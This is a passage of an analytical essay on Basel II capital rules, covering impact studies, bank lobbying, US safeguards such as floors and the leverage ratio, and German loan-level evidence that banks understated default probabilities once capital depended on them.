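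Differences in LGD estimates can produce a spread like this. For loans to companies, banks and governments, a quarter of the institutions reported an average LGD of 21.7% or less, and a quarter reported 39.4% or more. Because the requirement is proportional to LGD, an institution at the higher figure would need 1.8 times as much capital as one at the lower figure for borrowers with the same PD. Some of the gap may be real, since a bank that takes more collateral loses less. Curry illustrated the difficulty of estimating LGD with two experts who guess what a bank would lose if a borrower defaulted, one saying 20 cents on the dollar and the other 30. Nobody can easily show which of them is right, yet the second guess makes the capital requirement 50% higher than the first.

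The agencies concluded that the spread came more from differences in data and methods than from differences in institutions' loans. Some of the differences in data and methods came from unfinished systems, and others from choices that Basel II allowed. An institution could use its own default records or an outside database, pick the years to include, and choose the interest rate for discounting money recovered after a default.

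The comparison is good evidence that the approach gave banks a lot of discretion, but weak evidence about how they used it. The benchmark was one institution's estimate, so a bank 30% below it may have been too optimistic, or the benchmark may have been too cautious. Some institutions came out consistently low, which is more interesting because random error would not produce that pattern. But differences in how cautious banks were, or in the years their data covered, would produce it too. Plosser and Santos's test would check whether the low estimates came from banks with little capital to spare, but outsiders could not run it on these results because the agencies had promised to keep each institution's submission confidential. Supervisors later repeated this kind of comparison on models that banks were already using to set their capital.

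### QIS 5 and the incentive to move up

QIS 5 was the Basel Committee's last impact study before Basel II took effect. *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study* (2006) covers 56 large and 146 smaller G10 banks, and adds the 26 US institutions from QIS 4 to the large group where possible. Unlike QIS 4, it applied a factor of 1.06 that the Committee had added to the IRB formula, which raised risk-weighted assets for credit risk by 6%. The table gives the average change in minimum required capital from Basel I and the number of banks in each average.

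| | Standardised | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large G10 banks | +1.7% (30 banks) | −1.3% (43) | −7.1% (62) |
| Smaller G10 banks | −1.3% (130) | −12.3% (108) | −26.7% (12) |

The 26.7% fall for smaller banks comes from only 12 of the 146 banks. Of the smaller banks, 102 expected to adopt foundation IRB and 33 the standardised approach. Under the approach each bank was most likely to adopt, the average fall was 11.3% for smaller banks and 6.8% for large ones. As in the earlier studies, mortgages contributed most to the fall.

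The columns of this table cover different sets of banks, so the differences along a row don't reliably measure a bank's incentive to change approach. Suppose two banks of the same size each need capital of 100 under Basel I. The first calculates only the standardised approach and needs 95. The second calculates both approaches and needs 110 under the standardised approach and 95 under foundation IRB. The standardised average is then 102.5 and the foundation average is 95, which suggests a saving of 7%. The second bank, the only one that calculated both, would save 14%.

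The Committee avoided this with a separate calculation that, for each step, used only the banks that had calculated both approaches. The next table compares the results with the savings that the headline averages seem to imply.

| Saving in required capital | Implied by the headline averages | Same banks under both approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks, standardised to foundation IRB | 2.9% | 13.3% |
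| Large banks, foundation to advanced IRB | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Smaller banks, standardised to foundation IRB | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| Smaller banks, foundation to advanced IRB | 16.4% | 6.6% |

The headline averages understate the large banks' first step by more than ten percentage points and overstate the smaller banks' second step by almost as much. The Committee warned readers to use only the like-for-like figures to judge the incentive.

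Adding the steps together creates a similar problem, because the two figures describe largely different banks. A requirement that falls by 13.3% and then by 5.1% falls by 17.7% in all, but a bank moving from the standardised approach to advanced IRB would not necessarily get that reduction. Banks that planned to use foundation IRB typically calculated that and the standardised approach, while those that planned to use advanced IRB calculated that and foundation IRB. The Committee's counts show how few banks calculated all three. The 82 large G10 banks returned 135 calculations. Since 43 of them returned only one, the other 39 returned 92, so 14 must have completed all three. By the same arithmetic, just 6 of the 146 smaller banks did. A bank that gained a lot from the first step might have gained nothing from the second. If it lends mostly without collateral, for example, its own LGD estimates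 might be no lower than the 45% that the regulator sets under foundation IRB.

Foundation IRB required less capital than the standardised approach for 65% of the G10 banks that calculated both, and advanced IRB required less than foundation IRB for 79%. About a third of the banks would therefore have had no capital incentive to move from the standardised approach to foundation IRB, which the averages do not show.

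For a large bank that needs €10 billion of capital under the standardised approach, a 13.3% reduction frees €1.33 billion. If capital costs 5 to 10 percentage points a year more than borrowing, as in the earlier example, the bank saves €67 million to €133 million a year. It can save this much without understating any risk, as long as its estimates in the study were accurate.

The like-for-like comparison is the best evidence in these studies on the size of the incentive, but it has weaknesses. Only 39 of the 82 large G10 banks and 98 of the 146 smaller ones supplied more than one calculation, partly because some national supervisors had not asked for more. The Committee also noted that banks generally used less reliable data for the approach they did not plan to adopt. Banks in most countries had not fully counted the collateral and guarantees that would lower their requirements. If they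 left out more of these under the simpler approach, the saving from moving off it would look larger than it was.

### The four Swedish banks

The largest projected falls in capital requirements raised the question of whether the loans were really that safe. The four Swedish banks in QIS 5 calculated their requirements under both the standardised approach and foundation IRB, which they planned to use. The Swedish financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, reported in *Capital requirements for banks with Basel 2* (2006) that their requirement would fall by 1.2% under the standardised approach and by 25.8% under foundation IRB. The average fall for large G10 banks was 6.8% under the approach they were most likely to adopt.

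A larger share of lending to households explained part of the difference. But the Swedish requirements also fell by more than average on comparable amounts of household and company lending, so the mix of loans could not explain all of it. The supervisor suggested three other causes: Sweden's economy had been doing especially well; its banks had had low losses in recent years, which supplied most of the data in their models; and an earlier banking crisis had forced the banks to clear out poor loans and check new borrowers more carefully.

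The last of these would make the loans safer and so justify lower capital. The low recent losses might only make the loans look safer until the next recession. Finansinspektionen could not tell how much each cause contributed. It had not yet approved any of the models, and it intended to examine the question when it assessed them. An outsider with only the 25.8% figure could not have separated the causes.

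### Whether the estimates were too low or too high

The weaknesses in the data did not all push in one direction. Some made required capital look too low:

- The economy was good. Basel II calls for PDs that reflect a long-run average, but a bank's ratings still move with the economy, and a company with a rating of 5 in a good year may slip to 7 in a recession and receive a higher PD. The US agencies estimated that requirements for some portfolios could rise or fall by 20% or more over the cycle.
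- Few LGDs allowed for a downturn. The rules call for LGDs that reflect bad periods, when collateral sells for less. In QIS-4 only a handful of institutions made this adjustment, and only for some of their loans. In QIS 5 few banks had fully made it, and the Committee thought that many had underestimated the effect.
- Many institutions in QIS-4 left out some of the cost of a default, such as the expense of recovering the debt.
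- Many had less than the five to seven years of data that the rules require, and even longer records often lacked a full range of economic conditions.

Other gaps in the data made the projected capital requirement look too high. Most of the US institutions could not identify all the loans whose guarantees or collateral would have qualified for a lower requirement, so they reported the rest as unprotected. Some that lacked data deliberately chose a conservative estimate.

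The possible swing of 20% is larger than the 12.5% fall in QIS-4, so the timing of the study could matter a great deal. However, the 20% figure applies only to certain portfolios, which would not necessarily all deteriorate together. The treatment of downturn LGDs was a more straightforward fault, because the institutions had not applied a rule that would bind them later.

In November 2005 Powell said that the institutions' estimates looked very conservative on average and that QIS-4 might, if anything, understate the eventual fall. He attributed much of the reduction to the Basel II formulas themselves, which better data would not change. Curry had earlier cited a 2003 FDIC paper that supported this. The paper applied the formulas to PDs and LGDs based on twenty years of US loan losses and also found substantial reductions. Those estimates did not come from banks with capital to save, so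 the requirement could fall even if banks were not optimistic.

Three months after Powell's testimony, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the other two agencies called their joint analysis inconclusive. They could not say whether QIS-4 overstated or understated the capital that banks would need once Basel II took effect, because they could not measure most of the errors. That seems the safer reading. The FDIC's calculation gives good reason to think the formulas lowered requirements substantially, but it does not show whether the 26 institutions' estimates were too low. The results worried the agencies enough that they delayed the new rules and added safeguards.

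### What banks could collect

Minimum required capital is only one of the limits on a bank, so the projected fall overstates what many banks could save. The headline results left out the transitional floors, which Finansinspektionen described as preventing a bank's requirement from dropping below 95% of the old one in 2007, 90% in 2008 and 80% in 2009. A Swedish bank with a projected fall of 25.8% could therefore reduce its requirement by no more than 5% in the first year.

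The United States also had a leverage ratio, which required banks to hold capital equal to a minimum share of total assets, as Blum's model recommends. Powell's staff used the QIS-4 data to estimate how much Tier 1 capital each organisation's banks would need under Basel II to count as well capitalised. At 17 of the 26 organisations, the estimate was below 4% of total assets, the leverage ratio's minimum. Under the existing risk-based rules, it was below 4% at only 3. The leverage ratio would therefore have cancelled part of the relief for most of the organisations. It would also have weakened the incentive to understate risk further, since lowering PDs does not reduce the capital a bank must hold under the leverage ratio.

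A bank may also choose to hold more capital than regulators require. Finansinspektionen noted that the major credit-rating agencies strongly influence how much capital banks hold, and that it was unclear whether the agencies would accept a reduction without lowering a bank's rating. A lower legal minimum is worth less to a bank that needs a high rating to borrow cheaply.

### No capital at stake in the trial

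The impact studies estimate the size of the capital relief, but they are a poor test of banks' honesty. A bank that reported a low probability of default in a study saved no capital, because its actual requirement still followed Basel I. Banks therefore did not yet have the incentive to under-report risk that the economic models describe.

If anything, a calculating bank might have wanted to look riskier in the trials, because higher reported requirements might have led the Committee to choose a more lenient formula, which would have benefited banks for as long as the rules lasted. The Committee used the QIS 3 results to help set the 1.06 factor and kept the factor unchanged after reviewing QIS 5. But a single bank had little influence over an average of several hundred, and missing data is a simpler explanation for the conservative guesses in QIS-4. None of the regulators' reports on the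 studies shows that banks tried to manipulate the results in this way.

The same difficulty applies to low estimates. An institution that left downturn losses out of its LGDs in 2004 may have been unable to calculate them, or may not have tried. Either way, it faced no penalty and gained nothing. The only way to judge whether banks understated risk once capital depended on their estimates is to compare estimates made after the rules took effect with the defaults that followed, or with what other banks reported for the same borrowers.

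## What banks and regulators said the relief was for

While it was still drafting the rules, the Basel Committee said publicly that it wanted the IRB approach to require less capital than the standardised one. It consulted on three drafts, in June 1999, January 2001 and April 2003. After the second consultation, it issued a press release, *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), with two aims for the level of capital. The average bank on the standardised approach should need about as much capital as it did under Basel I, and "capital incentives between the standardised and IRB approaches should exist" to encourage banks to adopt IRB.

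According to The Global Treasurer's *The New Basel Accord and US Implementation* (2004), the Committee also wanted the formulas to avoid large changes in the banking system's total capital while giving banks "tangible incentives" to adopt the most advanced approaches. The 2004 agreement kept both aims. They are hard to reconcile, because if half of all lending moves to an approach that needs 10% less capital, total capital falls by 5%.

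Raising the requirement under the standardised approach can give banks a reason to move to IRB while they still hold as much capital as before. QIS 3 projected something close to this for large banks, whose requirement would rise from the Basel I level by 11% under the standardised approach but by only 3% under foundation IRB. By QIS 5, however, the average requirement for large banks had fallen below the Basel I level under both versions of IRB.

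Officials described the relief as a way to improve risk management. Laurence Meyer, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2001 that the new accord gave banks new incentives to measure risk better. He also thought capital charges had to follow economic risk reasonably closely to be effective. Powell told the Senate in 2005 that Basel II was meant to promote more disciplined risk management at the largest banks and to stop regulatory arbitrage from eroding their capital.

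These statements show that regulators intended the relief as an inducement. They are weaker evidence of the banks' motives, because a bank would have supported the plan whether it wanted better risk management or lower capital requirements.

### The comment letters of 2001

When the second draft came out in January 2001, supervisors did not expect it to raise capital requirements. The Canadian supervisor Nicholas Le Pan said so on the day of publication (Yellin 2001, *Banks gain flexibility to manage risks*). Over the next few months, banks applied the proposed formulas to their own loans and found that their requirements would rise.

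The Committee received more than 250 comments, which its page for the consultation, *Basel II: The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), lists with their lengths. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of large international banks, sent three documents totaling 169 pages. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represents derivatives dealers, sent 105 pages, Citigroup 56, and the People's Bank of China 4. Length is a crude measure, but it gives some idea of who had the staff to analyze the formulas in detail.

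They mainly complained that the promised relief was missing. American Banker's *How the Basel Panel Stumbled in Credit Risk*, which covers the letters, quotes Charles Ilako of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers: "we are yet to come across a bank that will see a reduction". He added that a higher charge would penalise banks with better methods. Richard Whiting of the Financial Services Roundtable, a US trade body, reported that IRB often required more capital from sophisticated banks than the standardised approach did, "directly contrary to the significant reduction intended by the committee".

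The banks blamed two features of the formula:

- It made them hold capital against average losses as well as unexpected ones. Interest and reserves already covered average losses, so banks regarded this as counting the same risk twice. The IIF called it "fundamentally misguided".
- It multiplied the bank's loss estimate by 1.5, to allow for the chance that the estimate was too low. Credit Suisse complained that the Committee had designed the rule around the "black sheep" of the industry.

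The first feature mattered most for risky loans. If the final formula had still included average losses, the requirement would have been about 8% higher for a company loan with a PD of 1%, and about 21% higher for one with a PD of 5%. The multiplier would have raised the requirement by half for every bank, even those with accurate estimates.

Both complaints were reasonable on technical grounds, and accepting either would have lowered the banks' requirements. The same was true of their objection to the treatment of collateral. The draft reduced the value of some collateral by 15%, in certain cases even when it was cash, so that $1 million of it would cover only $850,000 of a loan. William Alexander of First Union, a US bank, argued that the reduction covered the risk of faulty paperwork, which belonged under operational risk. The IIF wanted the Committee to drop the reduction or to use the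 loss given default to reflect doubts about enforcing a claim.

Banks also asked for capital rules closer to their own models. Citigroup wanted the rules to give more credit for diversification, since a bank that lends across many industries and countries is less likely to see all its borrowers fail together. The Committee had a reason to refuse this request, because it wanted the capital for each loan to depend on that loan alone.

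Several letters also raised concerns about competition. Credit Suisse and Bank One noted that investment banks, brokers and finance companies did similar business outside the accord. Citigroup doubted that national regulators would apply the accord equally.

The banks wrote these letters while negotiating over a formula, and those that wanted it lowered had a reason to stress that it was too high. But the Committee's own evidence also suggested it was. In its June 2001 press release, the Committee conceded that the proposals needed adjustment to meet its objectives, and said it expected to reduce the foundation IRB requirement for both company and household loans.

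### How the promise of an incentive shaped the formula

The Basel Committee had committed to lowering capital requirements under IRB, so any calculation that showed higher requirements became a reason to reduce what the formula required. Most of those calculations came from the banks. In an additional impact exercise later in 2001, the Committee asked banks to test a new risk-weight curve for loans to companies, governments and other banks. The new curve was generally lower than the January curve and considerably less steep. The final agreement left out average losses and the 1.5 multiplier.

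The new curve was also flatter, so a bank gained less by reporting a low PD. Colliard recommended flattening for this reason. The banks' lobbying therefore helped produce a formula that required less capital and was probably also harder to exploit, which complicates the view that it was simply a victory for the industry.

The negotiation also gives the clearest evidence that banks cared about relief. American Banker reported that once institutions had seen the figures, they no longer had an incentive to qualify for the advanced approach. A bank that wanted IRB mainly for better risk management might have complained about the capital requirement and adopted it anyway. The evidence is weaker because the banks were bargaining at the time, and threatening to stay away was an obvious way to get the formula changed.

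Legal scholars have offered an account in which relief is less central. In *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, Weber (2010) argued that from the 1990s, competition, technology and new financial products made large banks so complex that regulators could no longer judge their risks from outside. Regulators therefore built the banks' own internal models into the rules to get the information they lacked. Weber took this aim seriously, but thought the approach left regulators open to capture, both literally and in softer forms. Soft capture usually means that officials come to see a problem as the industry sees it, without anyone doing them a favour.

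The events of 2001 fit his account fairly well. The Committee could not say what its own formula would require until banks had calculated it, and it then adjusted the formula in the direction the banks wanted. But these events also fit a simpler explanation, that regulators corrected a mistake in a first draft. Regulators' response to the later impact studies is a better test, because by then the projections showed large reductions in required capital and regulators had to decide whether to accept them.

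### Did banks adopt IRB for the relief?

The largest US banking organisations would have to adopt Basel II and use its advanced approaches, although in 2001 Meyer had doubted that any US bank had good enough systems to qualify for them. GAO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2007), a report by the office that audits government programmes for Congress, put the number of these organisations at about eleven. Together they held close to half of US banking assets. Other banks could opt in, stay on Basel I or use a modest revision of it that regulators called Basel IA.

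Relief therefore cannot explain why those eleven banks adopted IRB. It could still explain how hard they lobbied over the formula. It could also explain how they chose their estimates, because a bank required to use IRB still decides how to measure its loans.

Officials at most of the core banks told the GAO that they had been improving their risk management for years and that preparing for Basel II had largely become part of that work. They also expected significant costs. Officials at banks considering opting in said they believed the framework would further improve their risk management. These interviews are weak evidence about motive, because a bank official is unlikely to volunteer to a government auditor that the attraction is a lower capital requirement.

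Banks elsewhere mostly had a choice, and QIS 5 recorded what they planned to do. Foundation IRB produced a lower capital requirement than the standardised approach for only 65% of the G10 banks that calculated both. Yet the Basel Committee (2006) expected very few large G10 banks to use the standardised approach. This seems to count against relief as the motive, since a bank seeking relief should have avoided IRB if it expected a higher requirement under it.

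The figures are not decisive. The 65% covers large and smaller banks together. Only 30 large banks calculated the standardised approach, and 98 smaller banks supplied more than one calculation, so the comparison includes at most 128 banks. That means IRB did not require less capital for at most about 45 banks. Among the smaller banks, 33 planned to stay on the standardised approach. If most of those 33 were among the 45, smaller banks were choosing roughly as one would expect if they were responding to the relief. We cannot tell from the two totals alone whether they were.

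Nearly all large banks, by contrast, planned to use IRB. The average large bank that calculated both approaches saved 13.3% by moving to foundation IRB, so relief was available to many of them. Some must still have planned to adopt IRB even though their own calculations in 2005 showed little or no saving. They may have expected to move on to advanced IRB, where the saving could be larger, or to find more collateral and guarantees once their systems were finished. They may also have thought that investors and rating agencies would look down on a large international bank that used the simple approach.

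At most, one can say that capital relief probably influenced banks' decisions to adopt IRB but was probably not necessary. Large banks had other reasons to adopt it, and smaller banks, for which a rating system was a heavier cost, seem more likely to have weighed the saving. A bank's reason for adopting IRB doesn't show whether its estimates were honest, since a bank that adopted it for prestige would still save capital by reporting a lower PD.

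### Two responses to the projected falls

The US agencies saw the results of QIS-4 as a problem with the rules. Williams (2005), then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress in May 2005 that the changes at individual institutions ranged from a fall of 47% to a rise of 56%. She did not think real differences in risk could explain such a range. The agencies had announced on 29 April that they would postpone the proposed US rule. Williams acknowledged that banks were already investing in new systems and feared foreign competitors would move first, but she called the delay the only responsible course.

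Powell said that all the agencies agreed the results were unacceptable. On 30 September 2005 they announced that they would go ahead with Basel II but add safeguards. They would limit how far a bank's capital requirement could fall during a transition of at least three years, keep the existing leverage ratio and revise the framework in light of experience. The proposed rule of September 2006 added a limit on the total fall across all Basel II banks.

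In May 2006 the Basel Committee reviewed similar evidence from QIS 4 and QIS 5, which showed an average fall of 6.8% in required capital for large G10 banks, and kept its scaling factor of 1.06. It acknowledged that good economic conditions had influenced the results and that banks had not yet dealt properly with downturn losses, but it could not measure these effects precisely and saw no case for a change at that stage. Its chairman, Jaime Caruana, said that supervisors had the means to ensure that banks kept a solid capital base, and would do so.

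*QIS5 results show US right to worry*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported at the time that one US regulator took the new results as proof that he had been right to be cautious, while Committee members stood by their decision.

US regulators and the Committee had similar doubts about the data, but the regulators would not let capital fall until they understood why it was falling, while the Committee would not raise the capital its formula required until better data showed that it had to. The difference is probably partly practical. The US fall was larger, at 15.5% after counting reserves, and the agencies could add safeguards to their own rule, whereas the Committee would have had to reopen an agreement among thirteen countries. The FDIC also had its own money at stake because it insured deposits. Powell noted that markets might let large banks run on very little capital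 because of the public safety net, and that regulators had a special duty to protect that net.

If the US agencies had wanted the rules to lower capital, they would have welcomed the projected fall of 15.5%. They had instead committed to keeping risk-based capital broadly at its existing level, according to the GAO, and they were prepared to delay the rules and annoy their largest banks to do it. The Committee's decision to leave the factor at 1.06 is harder to interpret, since it could have wanted relief for its own sake or simply not wanted to reopen a difficult negotiation.

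### How a floor caps the relief

Under a floor, a bank must hold at least a fixed percentage of the capital it would have needed under Basel I, even if the new rules require less. The table uses the example of a bank that needs $10 billion under Basel I and $7.4 billion under advanced IRB, a fall of 26%, which is about the median in QIS-4. For other countries, the table uses the floors for the advanced approach, which became available there a year after foundation IRB.

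| | US floor | Capital the US bank must hold | Floor elsewhere | Capital the foreign bank must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 95% | $9.5 billion | 90% | $9.0 billion |
| Year 2 | 90% | $9.0 billion | 80% | $8.0 billion |
| Year 3 | 85% | $8.5 billion | None | $7.4 billion |
| Afterwards | None | $7.4 billion | None | $7.4 billion |

A US bank needed its regulator's approval for each step down, so the transition could last longer than the table suggests.

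While a floor binds, a bank gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates. The US bank in the first year must hold the floor amount of $9.5 billion whether its models produce a requirement of $7.4 billion or $6.4 billion, so it has no immediate reason to understate its risk. A bank whose models produce $9.7 billion can still cut its requirement by up to $0.2 billion by lowering its estimates. A floor therefore weakens the incentive to understate risk most at the banks that report the largest reductions.

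A bank knows that the estimates it develops under a temporary floor are the ones it will use when the floor ends. It can build optimistic models during the transition, when they bring no benefit and so attract little suspicion, and then hold less capital a few years later. In the United States, the requirement for regulatory approval gave supervisors a chance to stop this if they could recognise it.

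The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to a permanent capital floor from 2011, under which the largest banks had to meet the ordinary risk-based requirement as well as the one from their own models. The Basel Committee agreed on a permanent international floor in December 2017, at 72.5% of the capital a bank would need under the standardised approaches.

### The other safeguards and the reward for a low estimate

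The safeguards limited capital relief in different ways, and some did much more than others to reduce the reward for a low estimate.

The scaling factor of 1.06 did not reduce the gain from lowering PD estimates. It raises the requirement for the €1 million loan in the worked example from €73,900 to €78,300 at a PD of 1%, and from €55,700 to €59,000 at 0.5%, so halving the PD saves €19,300 instead of €18,200. A multiplier makes every bank hold more capital, which is useful if estimates are too low on average, but it also increases the gain from lowering them by the same proportion.

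Under the aggregate limit in the US proposal, the agencies would modify the rules if minimum required capital across all Basel II banks fell by more than 10% during the trial run and the transition, which they would treat as a material reduction. The limit protects the banking system from a large overall fall, but it gives no single bank much reason to be careful. Suppose there are eleven banks of equal size, and one lowers its estimates enough to cut its requirement by a quarter. Total required capital falls by only about 2%. That bank keeps the whole saving, and the other ten share the consequences if the limit is eventually reached. If all eleven do the same, the total falls by a quarter and the agencies step in. The GAO also found that regulators had not decided how they would calculate the reduction or what they would do if it went past 10%.

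The proposed US rule would also have required a bank that could not get its own downturn estimates of loss given default (LGD) approved to calculate them as 8% plus 92% of its average LGD. An LGD of 10% would become 17.2%, and one of 45% would become 49.4%. The formula raises low estimates proportionally more than high ones, so it shrinks the gain from reporting a low LGD. A bank that lowered its LGD from 45% to 34% would save about 20% of its capital on the loan instead of 24%.

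The leverage ratio was the strongest of the permanent limits. Powell said that to count as well capitalised, a bank needs Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and a leverage ratio of at least 5% of its total assets. Suppose a US bank holds $100 billion of loans like those in the worked example. The risk-weighted standard requires $5.54 billion of capital at a PD of 1% and $4.18 billion at 0.5%, while the leverage ratio requires $5 billion at both. If the bank halves its reported PDs, it saves $0.54 billion instead of $1.36 billion, and any further cut saves nothing.

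Powell supported the leverage ratio because he doubted that any risk-based calculation could be complete. Basel II left out the risk from changes in interest rates on loans that banks hold to maturity, and the risk of running short of cash. The banks' estimates were subjective, and no model could predict a once-in-a-hundred-years loss with confidence. His staff calculated from the QIS-4 data that, without the leverage ratio, three of the 26 organisations would have needed Tier 1 capital of less than 2% of total assets to be well capitalised under Basel II.

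Powell nevertheless wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop, with the Basel II formulas set high enough that most banks would meet the ratio without trying. A binding leverage ratio also removes much of the reason to measure risk for capital purposes.

### Citigroup's case against the safeguards

The large US banks fought these changes. In March 2007, Citigroup's senior risk officer sent the agencies a letter that repeated the arguments of 2001 (Bushnell 2007). Citigroup supported the international agreement but objected to what the US agencies had added to it.

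Most of his letter concerns parity with foreign banks. Foreign competitors had lower floors for a shorter time, no limit on their combined reduction in capital and, in nearly every country, no leverage ratio. They also got a lower risk weight on loans to small and medium-sized companies, a provision the US proposal left out. US investment banks would have an advantage too, because their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, let them calculate capital under the international agreement without the US changes.

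Bushnell also defended the use of Citigroup's own models. The US rule would count a loan as a default if the bank lost 5% or more on it for credit reasons, even if the borrower had never missed a payment. A bank that sold a weakening loan at 94 cents on the dollar to reduce its risk would have to record a default, which would raise its estimates and its required capital. Citigroup would need one set of models for regulators and another for its business. This was a fair point, since the Basel Committee had relied on banks using the same estimates for both purposes as a check on their honesty.

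He thought QIS-4 did not justify the safeguards because it was a best-efforts exercise conducted at a good point in the credit cycle. Citigroup's own data indicated that its requirement would have risen above the Basel I level in a downturn. The FDIC had used twenty years of loan losses to calculate required capital and found substantial reductions, but the two findings need not conflict, because the average over twenty years can be low even if the worst years are high. Citigroup's experience also may not have been typical, since it had a large credit card business and cards were the main type of lending for which QIS-4 projected higher requirements.

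Arguments for accurate measurement and arguments for lower capital usually lead to the same request, which makes motives hard to tell apart. Government bonds are an exception, because Basel I's zero weight for national government debt barely reflects risk. Bushnell criticised Basel I as crude and called for capital that followed risk. But he also complained that foreign regulators were letting their local banks keep the zero weight on bonds in their own currency, while Citigroup would lose it. On this point he put competitive advantage ahead of risk sensitivity. Parity is a legitimate concern for a bank, and one item in a long letter does not prove much, but this is the letter's clearest conflict between accurate measurement and lower capital.

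Citi also commented on the supervisors' draft guidance for rating systems. It called the standards too prescriptive and asked for principles-based guidance that would give banks more flexibility in managing risk. The QIS-4 comparisons had already shown a drawback of such flexibility, which is that even a bank that sincerely wants to use the method that suits it will tend to decide that a method requiring less capital is the suitable one.

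Banks had direct access to the regulators writing the rules. *Meeting between FDIC and Citigroup Representatives Concerning the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (French, 2007) records that Citigroup's representatives met the FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, in February 2007. They presented the bank's systems for measuring risk and checking its ratings, and gave views generally consistent with a joint letter from Citigroup and three other large US banks. Such meetings are a normal part of rule-making, and French put this one on the public record. They are also one way the soft capture that Weber worried about could happen, since regulators learned how the models worked from people who would benefit if the models were approved.

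If capture occurred in the United States, it was incomplete, because the leverage ratio survived. Bushnell had predicted that the ratio would become the binding requirement for many Basel II banks and would push the safest of them either to hold more capital than the agreement required or to take more risk. Powell also expected it to bind at most large US banks, unless regulators changed the Basel II formulas to require more capital. They disagreed about whether this was a fault because they differed in how far they trusted the banks' estimates.

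## Loan-level studies of banks' reported risk

In 2007, German banks began using their own risk estimates to set capital, so a low estimate saved them money. Economists with access to confidential loan records in Germany and the United States have since compared banks' estimates with later defaults and with other banks' estimates for the same borrower.

### Germany's staged move to IRB

Behn and colleagues used the credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to which banks report exposures of €1.5 million or more. From 2008 banks also had to report each borrower's PD and each loan's risk weight, collateral and losses. The data run to 2012 and cover 1,603 banks. Only 45 of them adopted IRB, but they made about half of the loans. The register contains few mortgages because most are too small to be reported, although the impact studies had projected the largest falls in capital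 for mortgages.

A bank that wanted to use IRB had to move its loans to it in stages. Its plan divided its lending into portfolios, typically by business unit, and each portfolio moved once the supervisor had approved the models that rated its loans. This could take up to five years. Banks generally wanted to move as fast as they could to save capital, but supervisors had hundreds of models to examine and held back models with too little data. Once a portfolio had moved, the bank could not add or remove individual loans.

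While a portfolio's model awaited approval, the bank still reported PDs for that portfolio, because the supervisor wanted to see the model's results before approving it. Those PDs did not affect the bank's capital requirement, but the PDs it reported at the same time from approved models did.

Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two IRB banks. Bank A's portfolio has already moved, and Bank B's is still in the queue. Their PDs for the toolmaker should be about the same, but only Bank A saves capital by giving a low one. The study compares many such pairs with a regression:

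log(PD) = firm-year effect + bank-year effect + δ × IRB + loan controls + error

IRB equals 1 if the loan has moved to the IRB approach and 0 if it is still waiting to move. The firm-year effect removes anything that made a firm risky that year, and the bank-year effect removes a bank's general optimism that year. δ measures the remaining difference associated with the PD counting toward the bank's capital requirement. The regression also controls for the loan's size, its collateral and whether the bank is the firm's main lender.

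### Forecasts and defaults

The simplest comparison, which uses no regression, is between the average PD that the 45 banks reported and the share of loans that defaulted over the following year. The table gives both.

| | Moved to IRB: reported PD | Moved to IRB: defaulted | Still waiting: reported PD | Still waiting: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 2009 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
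| 2010 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2012 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The probabilities of default (PDs) that banks used to set capital requirements were too low in every year, including the years of recovery. Their other PDs were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. If an unexpected recession had caused the underestimates, both sets of PDs should have been too low.

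The two groups of loans went to different companies, though, so the portfolios that moved first may have had worse luck. The regression therefore uses only firms that had a loan of each kind in the same year, which leaves 50,798 of the 296,985 observations. For the same firm in the same year, PDs used to calculate capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than PDs that were not. The 22% estimate comes from the version with bank-year effects.

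At the sample's median PD of 0.38%, an unsecured loan of €1 million required about €51,900 of capital. If that PD was 22 to 29% too low, the correct PD was 0.49 to 0.54% and the correct capital requirement was €58,500 to €60,900.

One remaining doubt concerns the order in which portfolios moved, because the first models approved were the ones supervisors liked, and these may have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to capital. Behn and colleagues answered that the approved models were better at telling borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, so any difference in quality should have made their PDs more accurate. This is a point in favour of IRB, since ranking borrowers is half of what supervisors ask of a rating system. But it does not fully settle the doubt, because a model can rank every borrower correctly and still put every PD at half its true value.

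### The €34.7 billion estimate

To estimate the total shortfall, Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans by reported PD into four groups with equal numbers of loans. They then calculated the capital the formula would require if each group's actual default rate replaced its average PD.

| Reported PD | Unsecured lending | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital on reported PDs | Capital on actual defaults |
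|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | €580bn | about 9 | €10.8bn | €35.1bn |
| 0.12 to 0.39% | €147bn | 4.5 | €5.8bn | €11.5bn |
| 0.39 to 1.14% | €121bn | 2.7 | €8.0bn | €11.4bn |
| Above 1.14% | €156bn | 1.2 | €21.1bn | €22.3bn |
| All | €1,003bn | | €45.6bn | €80.3bn |

The difference is €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital the banks had to hold against these loans. Seventy per cent of it comes from the safest group, where the banks had lent the most without collateral and where required capital rises fastest with the probability of default (PD). Banks reported an average PD of 0.06% for those loans, but 0.53% of them defaulted. On Moody's scale, the first rate corresponds to a company three steps below the top rating and the second to one just below investment grade.

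The total is a rough calculation, and it probably overstates the shortfall for two reasons. The sample begins in a recession, while the rules require a PD that averages over good and bad years, so some of the extra defaults are due to the recession. Sorting loans by the PD that the bank reported also exaggerates the error for the safest loans, because even an honest bank rates some loans too safe by accident, and many of those end up in the safest group. The factor of nine for that group is therefore probably too high. Accidental errors should have the opposite effect on the riskiest group, making its reported PDs too high. They were instead too low by a factor of 1.2, so chance cannot explain the whole pattern.

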